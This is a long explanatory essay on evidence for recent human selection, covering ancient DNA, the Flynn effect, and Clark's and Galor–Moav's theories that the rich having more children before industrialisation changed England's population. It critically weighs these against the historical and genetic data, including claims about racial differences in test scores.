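The method that Akbari and colleagues used detects selection pressures that many populations shared and tends to miss local ones, and scores for complex traits mostly moved in the same direction in East Eurasia. Quillette argues that local pressures probably shaped human evolution and may have pushed groups apart, because the selection took place within populations that lived in different environments. But a pressure that two populations share doesn't make them diverge unless it is stronger in one of them. Reich expects future studies to find more shared pressures.

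Scores are also a poor way to compare living populations. A score that explains 2.6% of the differences among British people doesn't necessarily explain the difference between British and Nigerian averages, especially since it explains almost nothing among Nigerians. Uncorrected stratification can also exaggerate, hide or reverse a difference between groups.

In *The Strange, Secret, Open Triumph of Race Science*, the political writer Hanania argues more generally that human populations look different because different environments selected for different features, and that no principle of evolution requires bodies to change faster than minds. He therefore thinks it would be strange if average mental traits had stayed the same everywhere.

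Hanania is right that nothing exempts the brain from selection, and the ancient DNA doesn't support the old idea that the brain is exempt. But his argument gives no way to find out which traits differ, in which direction or by how much. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes this objection in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (2026). People in North Korea behave very differently from people in the Dominican Republic, and even Hanania presumably doesn't think that genes explain all of the difference. To say how much they do explain, he would need a research method, and he doesn't offer one.

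Both writers appeal to Reich. In a 2018 New York Times article, Reich accused many academics of "implausibly denying" that populations might differ genetically on average. He was equally critical of people who claim to know what the differences are and that they match racist stereotypes, a claim he described as "backed by no evidence". Hanania cites the first point and, according to Turkheimer, attributes the second to cowardice. The two points are consistent, and the 2026 study didn't provide the missing evidence, because it compared West Eurasians with their own ancestors.

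Family-based studies, tests of how well polygenic scores work in other populations and corrections for stratification remove most of the genetic evidence that people have offered for genetic explanations of racial gaps in test scores. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* goes slightly too far in arguing that they "cut directly against" such explanations, because they don't prove that the average genetic difference between any two populations is zero. Nobody currently has a reliable way to measure that difference, and a guess about its direction has no better support than the opposite guess.

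### When test scores rose and genetic scores fell

The twentieth century provides a good test of how closely people's performance follows their alleles. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade, for a total of about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. James Flynn documented this rise in many countries, and psychologists named it the Flynn effect.

Selection can't have caused a rise of 3 IQ points per decade, or 7.5 points per 25-year generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation requires parents to average 15 points above their own generation, which would happen if only the highest-scoring 38% of people had children. Alleles associated with more schooling were becoming slightly rarer in Iceland and the United States at the time, so genetic change there would, if anything, have lowered scores.

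Researchers still argue about the causes. The usual candidates are longer schooling, better food, fewer childhood infections, smaller families and more practice with abstract problems, all environmental changes. They also argue about whether people really became more intelligent. Scores rose much more on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so people may have become better at a particular style of thinking. The Infinitesimal likewise notes that both the structure and the average of IQ have changed across generations.

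The Flynn effect is compatible with a genetic rise in prehistory, but it was much faster. In less than two generations, the environment raised test scores by more than five times the 2.5 points that the direct method estimates for ten thousand years. At that pace, scores would rise by 25 points, the larger estimate, in about 83 years.

The environment can also lower performance. Many early farmers ate a poorer diet than the foragers before them, and disease spread in crowded villages. A farmer's child who was often hungry or ill might have grown up to reason less well than a healthier forager with a lower genetic score.

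## Did the rich leave more children before industry?

Two theories from economics connect natural selection with the Industrial Revolution. Both start from family size rather than DNA, and claim that before industry, people with certain traits became richer and therefore left more surviving children. This could change a population only if children inherited the traits strongly enough, which is a separate problem. But both theories fail if the rich didn't have larger families.

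### Why better farming didn't make people richer

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population grows whenever ordinary people have more than they need to survive. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before, and incomes fall until most people are near subsistence again. Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, put this into a formula:

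income per unit of labour = (*AX* / *H*)^*α*

*A* is the level of technology, *X* the amount of land, *H* the total labour, and *α* a number between 0 and 1. A new plough that doubles *A* makes everyone richer at first. Once the labour force has doubled too, *AX* / *H* returns to its original value, and twice as many people live as poorly as before.

The historical record fits this fairly well. Galor and Moav cite estimates that output per person in western Europe hardly grew in the first thousand years AD, then grew by 0.14% a year until 1820. That is 3.5% per generation, too little for anyone to notice, though output per person tripled over the 820 years. In China, advanced farming supported a very dense population but didn't make it rich.

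The same logic applies to families within one village. *Malthus and Darwin*, a chapter manuscript by the economic historian Gregory Clark, puts the pre-industrial average at about five children born per woman, of whom only about two could survive if the population was to stay the same size. If better-off couples raised three children and poor couples one, the population wouldn't grow, but more and more of its members would have well-off ancestors.

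### Two kinds of parents

The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav built a model of how this could lead to industry. In it, "quantity type" parents care mainly about having many children, while "quality type" parents care more about investing in each child. Economists use "quality" to mean whatever raises the child's later earnings, such as education.

In the model, parents work long enough to buy subsistence, then spend the rest of their time on children. The number of children is therefore the share of time left over divided by the share each child takes. For simplicity, each person has only one parent, so one child per person keeps the population constant.

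Suppose, using invented numbers, that subsistence costs 1 and a child takes up 20% of a parent's time. The quality type spends another 5% on educating each child, which raises the child's earnings by 20%. A quantity-type parent who could earn 1.25 by working full time needs 1/1.25, or 80%, of their time to survive. The remaining 20% is enough for one child. A quality-type parent could earn 1.50 and needs only 67% of their time to survive. The other 33% is enough for 1.33 children, even though each child takes 25%.

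The model also assumes that parents stop giving a larger share of their time to children once they are comfortable. If the limit is half their time, the result changes as everyone gets richer:

| Full-time earnings, quantity type | Full-time earnings, quality type | Children, quantity type | Children, quality type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

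In the top row, which represents the Malthusian era, the quality type spreads because its children earn more. The first quality-type parents, however, are at a disadvantage. They earn no more than their neighbours but spend more on each child, so in this example they have only 0.8 children. Their descendants overtake the others only if education raises earnings enough, which here means by at least 7%. Galor and Moav assume that the real return was high enough.

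As the quality type becomes more common, average education rises and technology advances faster. Rapid change makes old skills obsolete, so education becomes more valuable and parents invest more in it. Once the quality type reaches a certain share of the population, this feedback sustains itself, and even the quantity type starts to educate its children. Galor and Moav identify this point with the Industrial Revolution. They think earlier bursts of invention died out because too few parents responded to them with more education.

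Industry then removes the quality type's advantage. Once subsistence takes up only a small part of everyone's time, higher earnings no longer lead to more children, and the type that spends less time on each child has more of them (the bottom row). In the model's very long run, the quality type disappears. Growth continues because technology by then changes so fast that all parents find education worthwhile.

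The model therefore makes a prediction that historians can check: richer people should have had more surviving children before industrialisation and fewer afterwards.

### Does the trait have to be genetic, or intelligence?

The inherited trait in the model is the weight parents give to a child's education compared with having another child. Galor and Moav state in a note that their theory works equally well whether children learn this preference or inherit it genetically, and that cultural transmission would probably be faster. Brown University's press release, *New theory explains economic growth in terms of evolutionary biology* (2002), was less careful and described a "genetic predisposition" for careful child-rearing and an "evolutionary leap". The paper encourages a genetic reading, since its examples of fast human evolution are milk digestion and the sickle-cell allele.

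The trait could be intelligence, but it doesn't have to be. Galor and Moav sketch a version in which people differ in ability. Able children gain more from education, so their parents invest more in them, and these children go on to earn more and have larger families. But Galor and Moav preferred not to rely on this version, because most evolutionary biologists at the time thought that intelligence had changed little since our species appeared.

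They argue that a preference for quality could have started to spread later. In foraging bands, people shared food and childcare, so parents who wanted to invest heavily in their own children gained little by it until farming and the nuclear family changed that. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper has no data on the preference in any period. Ancient DNA has since weakened the case for ruling out ability, because alleles linked to test scores became more common after farming began, whatever effects they had at the time.

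### Clark's wills

Clark searched English wills for evidence that the rich had larger families, and made the results the centre of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). *Survival of the Richest*, an earlier article he wrote with Gillian Hamilton, had reported the main finding for 1585 to 1638. *Malthus and Darwin*, the manuscript of the book's sixth chapter, gives the details for 2,731 men.

Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men who left £1,000 or more had over four. These figures include bachelors. Wealth predicted the number of children much better than literacy or social rank did, perhaps because job titles were vague. A "carpenter" could be a labourer without savings or an employer who built and leased houses.

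The number of children a man left also depended on where he lived. Will-makers in the country left 2.92 on average, those in smaller towns 2.39, and Londoners only 1.96. A man needed to leave about 2.07 children for two to reach the age of 16, since some would still be young when he died, so London will-makers weren't replacing themselves.

Poor men might have left some children out of their wills because they had nothing to give them, which would exaggerate the link between wealth and family size. Clark first checked the ratio of sons to daughters. Fathers were much more likely to omit daughters, often because a married daughter had already received her dowry, so if omissions were common, the wills would name far more sons than daughters. They name 1.04 sons per daughter, close to the expected ratio of 1.03. Clark then looked only at whether a man named any child at all, since even a poor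 man was unlikely to leave out all of his children, and found that the link with wealth was just as strong.

The evidence for earlier centuries is more indirect. When a tenant who held land directly from the king died, royal officials recorded the heir. Clark estimates from how often the heir was a son that these tenants had about 1.8 surviving sons each in 1250–1349 and again in 1450–1500, nearly twice the national average. In the manor of Halesowen, near Birmingham, all 40 of the richest families of 1270–82 still had descendants holding land there in 1348, compared with 25 of the 70 poorest. Some of the other poor families may have moved away rather than died out.

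The highest nobility was an exception. About a quarter of deaths in the families of dukes and kings between 1330 and 1479 were violent. In 1480–1679 these families barely replaced themselves. They began to have clearly more children than the average person only after 1730, when far fewer of them died in battle or by execution. So "the rich" in Clark's argument means people such as prosperous farmers and merchants.

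### Moving down in the world

The number of large farms and profitable businesses hardly grew in this period. If rich men had two adult sons each, many of the sons had to end up poorer than their fathers. Clark calculated how this would have worked in Suffolk around 1620–38. The third and fifth columns of the table follow from his counts of men and sons.

| Assets left at death | Men | Share of men | Adult sons | Sons per man | Share of the next generation |
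|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No will | 2,204 | 61% | 2,125 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Under £10 | 140 | 4% | 135 | 0.96 | 3% |
| £10 to £499 | 985 | 27% | 1,448 | 1.47 | 34% |
| £500 to £999 | 116 | 3% | 220 | 1.90 | 5% |
| £1,000 or more | 168 | 5% | 338 | 2.01 | 8% |

Men with at least £500 made up 8% of one generation and fathered 13% of the next. Clark concludes that nearly half of their sons must have died in a lower wealth class than their fathers.

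According to Clark, these sons brought their families' habits with them. A craftsman whose grandfather had been a rich merchant might still save, read and keep out of fights. Clark describes the middle class as "patient, less violent, harder working, more literate, more thoughtful", and argues that its values spread through English society over the centuries as its descendants did.

Clark suggests that settled farming with secure property rewarded saving, whereas earlier ways of life had rewarded aggression. Among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, men over 40 who had killed someone had 6.99 children on average, and other men that age had 4.19. These figures leave out men who died while trying to kill, so they overstate how much killing helped. Deaths from violence were around ten times as common in the forager and similar societies that Clark lists as in medieval England. Fighting was a poor way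 to gain resources there, and the class that did most of it had few surviving children.

Of these habits, the wills give evidence only about literacy, which predicted family size much less well than wealth did. The rest is inference.

The book leaves open whether the habits spread through upbringing or genes, but Clark has since leaned towards genes. Collins (2014), in *The genetic basis of social mobility*, recalls that much of the controversy arose because Clark raised the possibility of a genetic basis in articles and talks after the book's publication. Clark's later study, *The Inheritance of Social Status*, covered 422,215 English people born into one set of linked families. It found that the similarity in status between relatives shrank by a factor of only 0.8 with each generation, and that this rate hadn't changed since 1600. Clark argues that genetic inheritance would produce this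 pattern.

### How typical were the men who left wills?

In the Suffolk table, 61% of men left no will, and nobody counted their sons. Clark assumed that they had 0.96 sons each, the same as the poorest men who left wills.

The guess that men without wills had 0.96 sons each is probably reasonable. It implies that the number of men grew by 18% in a generation, while other historians estimate 21% for England as a whole. To reach 21%, men without wills would need 1.01 sons each. If they had had nearly as many sons as the rich, the population would have grown far faster than it did. This check assumes that Suffolk was growing about as fast as the rest of the country.

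A better solution is to use records that include the poor. Boberg-Fazlic, Sharp and Weisdorf, in *Survival of the Richest?* (2011), used church registers of baptisms, marriages and burials from 26 parishes across England. The registers don't record wealth, but they sometimes give a man's occupation, which the team used to sort 9,925 fathers into Clark's seven wealth groups. They then counted the children who reached age 15. The table compares the top two groups (gentry, merchants and professionals) with the bottom two (labourers, servants and small farmers).

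| Period in which the family began | Extra surviving children in the top groups |
|---|---|
| Before 1575 | +1.8 |
| 1575–1624 | +1.3 |
| 1625–1674 | +0.8 |
| 1675–1724 | 0.0 |
| 1725–1774 | 0.0 |
| 1775–1824 | −0.6 |

This confirms Clark's finding for the period of the original wills, but also shows that the period favoured his result. Most men who died between 1585 and 1638 had married a few decades earlier, when the gap between rich and poor in the parish data was widest. The gap had disappeared by 1700, two or three generations before the first cotton mills.

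Clark and Neil Cummins collected a larger set of wills, covering 1500 to 1914, in which the rich left more children until about 1780, rather than 1700 as in the parish records. Part of the difference may come from the parish data's use of occupation, which is a rough measure of wealth. In the larger set of wills, occupation no longer predicted family size once Clark and Cummins took wealth into account. The parishes were also mostly rural, and rich families seem to have left them for the cities in the eighteenth century. The date of 1700 may therefore be somewhat too early, but in both sources the advantage had disappeared by the time industrialisation was well under way.

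The registers also show why richer men had more children. In the early decades, their wives married two to three years younger than the wives of poor men and had their children closer together. Better survival seems to have contributed little, so the name "survival of the richest" is slightly misleading. A later analysis of the same parishes found that children under 15 died at about the same rate in every class.

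Boberg-Fazlic and colleagues give less weight to the downward mobility. They compared the occupations of 1,396 fathers and sons. About half of the merchants' and professionals' sons moved into other groups, mostly lower ones. But the top groups were small, so their sons made up only 5% to 10% of the men in each of the other five groups.

That is a small share in one generation, but it could build up. If 5% of the men in the lower groups were newcomers from the top in every generation, 40% of male lines there would have passed through the top within ten generations. But about half of the merchants and professionals had come from below, so many of these lines would have spent only a generation or two at the top. That makes it hard to picture the rich as a separate stock that gradually replaced the poor.

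### Counting people who had no children

The parish study compared fathers, so it left out everyone who never became one. de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, went back to the same registers to include them. They multiplied four quantities for each class:

surviving children per woman = share who marry × share of wives who have any children × births per mother × share of children who reach 15

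Upper-class mothers had more births than poorer mothers, but a smaller share of upper-class women became mothers. About 68% of upper-class daughters married, compared with about 80% of labourers' daughters, and upper-class marriages were more often childless. The lower marriage rate alone means that upper-class wives needed 18% more children than poor wives for the two classes to have the same number of children per woman.

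When de la Croix and colleagues combined the four quantities, the upper classes lost their lead. Traders and larger farmers had 0.23 more surviving children per woman than the upper classes and 0.14 more than the lower classes, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. The team calculates that such differences would have raised the middle classes from 13.7% to 23.6% of the population in ten generations. Ohler (2026) points out in *Selection and evolutionary growth in pre-industrial Germany* that this assumes every child stays in its parents' class.

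The study is a serious correction to the earlier parish results, but it doesn't refute the evidence from wills. Clark's will-makers included bachelors and childless men, and the rich still had about twice as many children. Clark also ranked men by wealth, while de la Croix and colleagues ranked women by the occupations of their fathers and husbands, so a woman from a rich family who never married counts only in the latter study. De la Croix and colleagues' main estimates also average over marriages from 1538 to 1836, which combines the decades when the rich had many more children with a long period when they didn't.

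Migration could also distort the marriage data. To count as unmarried, a woman had to be baptised and buried in the same parish without marrying there. A merchant's daughter who married a man in another town and stayed there drops out of the data, while her unmarried sister at home remains. If rich daughters left to marry more often than poor ones, the data would make them look less likely to marry than they were. De la Croix and colleagues argue that selective migration doesn't explain their results.

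Germany looks more like Clark's England. Ohler studied 10,323 couples who married between 1600 and 1850 in Wittgenstein, a poor, hilly district in western Germany. High-status couples had one to two more surviving children than low-status couples. Again, the wife's age at marriage explained most of the difference in births (83%), the spacing of births explained the rest, and children of all classes died at similar rates. But celibacy and childlessness didn't vary with status there. In France before the Revolution, the rich had only a moderate advantage, according to the research Ohler cites. So England, the first country to industrialise, wasn't the only one where the rich had large families.

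### Did smaller families leave more descendants?

Galor and Moav's theory requires rich people to have many children. It also requires a trade-off, in which parents who have fewer children and invest more in each end up with more descendants.

The best evidence for this comes from Quebec. In *Human Genealogy Reveals a Selective Advantage to Moderate Fecundity* (2019), Galor and Klemp used a genealogy of nearly half a million people who lived there between 1608 and 1800. They wanted to measure fecundity, a couple's biological capacity to have children, separately from how many children the couple wanted. To do this, they used the time between a couple's wedding and their first birth, because couples who conceive easily tend to have a child soon after marrying. *Be Fruitful and Multiply?* (Galor and Klemp, 2014), an earlier version of the study, explains the method.

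Highly fecund couples had the most children, but Galor and Klemp found that moderately fecund couples had the most descendants several generations later. This is probably because children from somewhat smaller families received more food, attention and schooling, and so were better able to raise families of their own. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of three generations of Finns, reports the same kind of trade-off.

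*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* (Labuda, Harding and colleagues, 2022), which also uses Quebec genealogies, seems at first to contradict this because it found that large families left the most descendants. But it counted only children who married, so its measure of family size already includes part of what Galor and Moav call quality. By this measure, a couple with eight children, three of whom married, had a smaller family than a couple with five who all married.

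Quebec, however, is a strange place to test a theory about scarce land. Its population grew by about 2.6% a year between 1681 and 1850, doubling every 27 years, because settlers could keep clearing new farms. Fecundity is also a couple's biological capacity to have children, not their preference for how many to have. The Quebec results show that couples with moderately sized families could have the most descendants in the long run, but not that richer or more education-minded parents had families of that size.

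It is also unclear how far couples chose the size of their families. Clark and Cummins (2025), in *How Long do Wealth Shocks Persist?*, conclude that among rich English families who married before 1880, the number of children was close to random, a "biological lottery". If so, these parents weren't choosing between having more children and investing more in each, as Galor and Moav describe. Other economists have found that births in English parishes fell in hard years, even within marriage, so some couples probably limited their families. Clark's theory requires only that the rich had more children, whether or not they planned them.

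### China and Japan

If the rich had more children in most farming societies, that alone can't explain why England industrialised first. Clark argues in *A Farewell to Alms* that the advantage was weaker in Asia than in England. He argues that neither the samurai of Japan nor the imperial lineage of Qing China had many more surviving sons than ordinary people.

This comparison is between different social classes. Samurai and imperial kinsmen belonged to hereditary elites and lived largely on stipends. Their closest English counterparts are the dukes, who by Clark's own figures had barely enough children to replace themselves for centuries, while prosperous commoners had large families. A fair test would compare Chinese and Japanese merchants and landowners with the English will-makers.

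Clark argues in his chapter on the wills that wealth probably had a stronger effect on reproduction in polygamous societies than in Europe, because rich men could have children with several women. That is a reason to expect a larger effect in China than in England, since wealthy Chinese men could take concubines while wealthy Englishmen could have only one wife at a time. The records of the samurai and the Qing lineage don't establish that England's rich were unusually fertile.

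### How large was the advantage, and how long did it last?

There is good evidence that propertied English commoners of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries had one to two more surviving children than the poor. This advantage was shrinking by the middle of the seventeenth century and had disappeared by 1700 or 1780, depending on the source. It is therefore well documented for about six to ten generations, but it could have lasted about twenty if the medieval records of heirs are reliable.

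## Could selection have caused the Industrial Revolution?

If propertied English families raised more surviving children than the poor from 1250 to 1800, selection had about 20 generations to change the population. How much it could change also depends on the heritability of the traits that made people rich, and on the selection differential, which is the difference between the parents' average for those traits and the average of their whole generation.

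### Twenty generations of selection

Suppose the trait is something like patience, with a heritability of 0.3. If parents averaged 0.1 standard deviations above their generation's mean, the mean would rise by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.6 over 20 generations. If parents averaged only 0.02 above it, the total rise would be 0.12.

The larger figure could matter a great deal, especially for the number of exceptional people. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. Raising the average by 0.6 standard deviations makes people at that level six times as common, while raising it by 0.12 makes them one and a half times as common. But the number of these people can't be decisive by itself. In 1800 China had more than 30 times England's population, so even if its average was only equal to England's in 1250, it had at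 least five times as many such people as England would have had after the larger rise.

If we place the men in Clark's Suffolk wills of 1620–38 on a bell curve of wealth and count each man once per adult son, the fathers average 0.22 standard deviations above all men. That is the selection differential for wealth. To evaluate the theory, we need the differential for a heritable trait such as patience, which nobody measured in these men. If a trait increased family size only by making people richer, its differential is 0.22 multiplied by its correlation with wealth.

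Modern data give a rough idea of that correlation. Bowles (2007) collected some of the evidence in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, to support a critical review of Clark's book in *Science*. A measure of fatalism correlated with earnings at about 0.2. In an older American study, personality measures had an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations on occupational status. Impulsiveness, the measure closest to the habits Clark describes, had a third of that effect, and its true effect could have been zero. The table applies these figures to the Suffolk differential, assuming a heritability of 0.3 and eight generations, the middle of the range that the records document well.

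| Link between trait and wealth | Selection differential | Rise in 8 generations | Rise in 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (impulsiveness) | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.09 (average of the personality measures) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 (fatalism) | 0.044 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 (needed for the larger figure) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Some of the calculation's assumptions are generous. The Suffolk wills date from a time when rich families were unusually large, and it assumes that wives stood out from other women as much as their husbands did from other men. It also assumes that genes link the trait to wealth. If rich fathers taught their sons patience and also left them money, patient men would have been richer without any allele becoming more common.

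Other assumptions may be too strict. Questionnaires measure personality imprecisely, and medieval England may have rewarded different traits than modern America does. Most modern estimates put the heritability of intelligence above 0.3. So a rise of 0.6 is possible, but nothing in the family records makes it more likely than a rise of 0.1.

### Does a family's character fade?

Bowles also argued that personality passes too weakly from parents to children for Clark's theory to work. In a survey of many studies, the average correlation between a parent's personality and a child's was 0.13. If sons simply learn from their fathers, the correlation between grandfather and grandson is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.02. If genes cause the whole resemblance, the correlation halves with each generation and falls to about 0.03 between a great-grandfather and his great-grandson. Bowles concluded that the resemblance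 almost vanishes within a century.

This objection is stronger against cultural inheritance than against genetic inheritance. A great-grandson carries only an eighth of a man's genes, so may resemble him very little. But if the man had many descendants, many people now carry copies of his alleles, and the population's average depends on the number of copies, not on who carries them. If genes explain all of a parent-child correlation of 0.13, heritability is 0.26. With a selection differential of 0.1 per generation, the average would still rise by 0.52 in 20 generations.

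If children instead learn habits only from their parents, a correlation of 0.13 with each parent means that they keep about 26% of their parents' average lead over the population. A selection differential of 0.1 then raises the average by 0.026 in the first generation, but only 0.007 of that gain survives into the next. However long the selection lasts, the average never rises more than about 0.035 above where it began. Clark's argument could avoid this limit if children also learned from their neighbours, because a thrifty village would then raise thrifty children whoever their parents were. But habits could then spread even if the rich didn't have larger families.

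### Clark's surnames and cousins

Clark's later research suggests that families change much more slowly than Bowles assumed. According to *Social mobility in the UK, as revealed by research on surnames* (Clark 2022), most English people had surnames by 1300, so historians can follow the average status of a rare surname for seven centuries. *A Farewell to Alms* had described great social mobility in medieval England, but in a 2014 book, Clark estimated the correlation in status between successive generations at about 0.75 in England and several other countries. *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness*, a review of research on inequality, reports that people with Norman surnames were still overrepresented at Oxford and Cambridge in the late twentieth century.

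The 2023 study of English lineages, which covers people born from 1600 to 2022, replaced surnames with family trees. Clark compared relatives as distant as fourth cousins using a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1918:

correlation between relatives = *h*² × ((1 + *m*) / 2)^*n*

Here *n* is the number of steps between the relatives (1 for siblings, 3 for first cousins, 9 for fourth cousins), and *m* is the genetic correlation between husbands and wives. If people marry at random, *m* is zero and the resemblance halves with every step, but it shrinks more slowly if they marry people like themselves. Clark estimates that the resemblance is multiplied by 0.79 at each step, which requires an *m* of about 0.57. The table compares the observed correlations in occupational status, for men born between 1780 and 1859, with the formula's predictions for a heritability of 0.7.

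| Relatives | Observed | Random marriage (*m* = 0) | Similar spouses (*m* = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| First cousins | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Second cousins | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Third cousins | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Fourth cousins | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

If a family keeps 0.79 of its lead each generation, 39% remains after four generations, compared with 6% if the lead halves each time. Clark attributes this persistence to spouses matching on a general social ability, which occupation and years of schooling only roughly indicate.

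Two other results seem to favour a genetic explanation. Sons who were young when their fathers died resembled them in status almost as much as other sons did. Mothers' families predicted children's education and occupations as well as fathers' families did, even though men controlled most property and careers. *Matriline versus Patriline* reports the same pattern for England from 1754 to 2023, except in wealth, where the father's side mattered much more.

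The evidence on spouses' DNA is mixed. Clark cites a study of 7,780 British couples in which the genetic correlation for schooling was 0.65, higher than the theory requires. Estimates from another British study and a Norwegian one were nearer 0.4, with wide margins of error. Couples also tend to come from the same region, and shared regional ancestry can make their genetic scores similar even if they didn't choose each other for any trait.

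### Genes or inherited advantage?

Clark admits that these data can't prove genetic causation. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* that the data can't even distinguish genes from everything else that families pass on. Fisher's formula gives the heritability only if relatives share nothing relevant except genes. Otherwise, the quantity Clark calls heritability includes genes, money, contacts, schooling and manners, and *m* measures how similar spouses are in all of these combined.

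A reanalysis of Clark's data found that all seven measures of status were correlated with the father's wealth. The kinds of relatives whose fathers were more alike in wealth were also more alike in occupation, with a correlation of 0.91 across the different kinds. Similarity in anything that families share will decline from siblings to cousins, so this correlation doesn't show that money caused the resemblance, and the smooth decline in Clark's table isn't evidence for genes.

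The test using children whose fathers had died has the same weakness. A merchant's son who lost his father usually still had his father's money, his relatives and his mother's help. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, another critique of the 2023 study, also objects that Clark's model leaves out cultural transmission.

Clark also included many people in multiple pairs. The 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins in one calculation came from only 1,878 people. When Benning and colleagues used one pair per surname, distant cousins resembled each other far more than Clark had reported, so the close fit to Fisher's formula depends partly on how Clark counted the pairs.

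They also found that the correlation between parents and children has generally fallen over time, which contradicts Clark's claim that social mobility hasn't changed. In Clark's own marriage records, the correlation in occupational status between grooms and their fathers similarly fell from 0.63 in 1837–59 to 0.34 in 1980–2021. But the correlation between grooms and their fathers-in-law fell about as steeply. Clark treats occupation as a noisy measure of underlying status, and infers from the ratio of the two correlations that the similarity between husbands and wives in underlying status has stayed about the same since 1837. Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2022), in *Measuring Mobility*, argue that conventional measures understate how long status lasts. Both correlations could have fallen because occupation became a noisier measure, since a job title today may be a poorer guide to a person's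 position than "labourer" or "gentleman" was in 1840. But greater mobility could also have weakened both correlations.

Even if Clark is right about the genes, the lineage studies don't show that the English changed genetically. Strong inheritance makes a response to selection possible, but showing that one happened requires measuring the population's average at different dates.

### What economic historians objected to

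Several economic historians criticised the book in a 2008 symposium in the *European Review of Economic History*. The title of McCloskey (2008), *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'*, comes from an exchange in which Scott Fitzgerald supposedly remarked that the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replied that they have more money. McCloskey places Clark on Fitzgerald's side and most economic historians on Hemingway's. If Hemingway was right, the correlation between wealth and any heritable trait in the calculation above is zero, and the rich could have had twice as many children as the poor for 20 generations without changing anyone's character.

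Robert Allen, who also reviewed the book in 2008, found all its main claims questionable, including its dismissal of institutions and its biological account of middle-class values. He instead attributes the Industrial Revolution to Britain's expensive labour and cheap capital and coal. A machine that costs £10 a year and replaces one worker would save money where that worker earns £12 a year, but not where the wage is £8. An inventor in the high-wage country therefore has a reason to develop the machine, even if people in both countries are equally patient and clever.

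Allen argued that Britons invented spinning machines first because hand spinners' pay was rising, but Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected records of spinners' earnings and found that spinning was badly paid. This weakness in Allen's theory isn't evidence for Clark's, though, because there are many other explanations.

Clark's main argument against institutional explanations is that medieval England already had secure property, low taxes and fairly free markets, but did not industrialize for another 500 years. If good incentives were enough, growth should have started much earlier. This argument is strong against the view that secure property alone produces industry, but weaker against explanations that depend on something new in the eighteenth century, such as cheap coal near growing cities or a scientific culture that put craftsmen in touch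 with scholars.

Much of the symposium was instead about whether pre-industrial incomes stayed as flat as Malthus's theory predicts. Clark argued in a reply that they did and, according to the blog Uneven and Combined Thoughts, was still defending that view in 2022. The selection argument doesn't depend on that view, because the rich could have had more children than the poor even if average incomes had doubled between 1250 and 1800.

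### Why England, and why then?

The timing fits poorly with a slow genetic cause. English productivity seems to have hardly grown before about 1600. It then rose by 2% or 3% per decade until the late eighteenth century, and by 5% or 6% per decade in the early nineteenth. On Clark's account, selection had been at work for 350 years before growth began, and growth sped up only after the rich had lost most or all of their advantage in family size, when the selected traits should have been spreading more slowly or not at all.

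Galor and Moav's model can explain such a delay, because growth takes off only once the share of education-minded parents passes a threshold. But nobody can measure where that threshold lies, so the model would fit almost any date. The slow start around 1600 is also a problem for historians who credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained power over the king.

It is even harder to explain by selection why England industrialised first. Bowles lists evidence that the rich had more surviving children in Austria, southern Germany, Sweden, France and fifteenth-century Tuscany, and among the Kipsigis, cattle herders in Kenya. In some of these places, wealth passed from parents to children at least as reliably as in England. The Netherlands was as commercial as England, and richer for much of the seventeenth century, but didn't industrialise first.

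Moav treats similar findings from Germany and China as support for the theory in *Evolution and the Industrial Revolution*. They do support the claim that more successful people had larger families in many farming societies. But because the pattern was so widespread, selection is a poor explanation for England's lead. It could at most have been a background condition that several regions shared, while something else determined which of them industrialised first.

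### What the ancient genomes can rule out

In West Eurasia as a whole, selection on the cognitive scores was close to zero over the last 2,000 years. This does not rule out Clark's hypothesis, because a short episode of selection could easily go undetected.

Akbari and colleagues measure selection in windows of 2,000 years and express it as a rate per ten thousand years. If a score rose by 0.15 standard deviations in 500 years and stayed level for the other 1,500, its average rate in the window would be 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 standard deviations per ten thousand years. The standard error for the full series is about 0.12. A window a fifth as long as ten thousand years, with the same number of people, would have a standard error about five times as large, or 0.6, so a rate of 0.75 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

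The table converts three possible rises in a trait into rates of this kind. The conversion assumes that selection acted on the trait itself, that its heritability is 0.3 and that the score explains 5% of the trait's variance. The last column shows the rate if the change happened only in England and English people made up a tenth of the sample.

| Rise in the trait | Rise in the score | Rate if all of West Eurasia changed | Rate if only England changed |
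|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

Because the error is about 0.6, only a rise of 0.6 throughout the region would be easy to see. Uncertain dates make a change within Clark's period even harder to detect, since the whole period is only 20 generations long. Akbari and colleagues, discussing a different kind of signal, say that they can't resolve changes lasting 10 to 20 generations because the skeletons' dates are uncertain by about that much.

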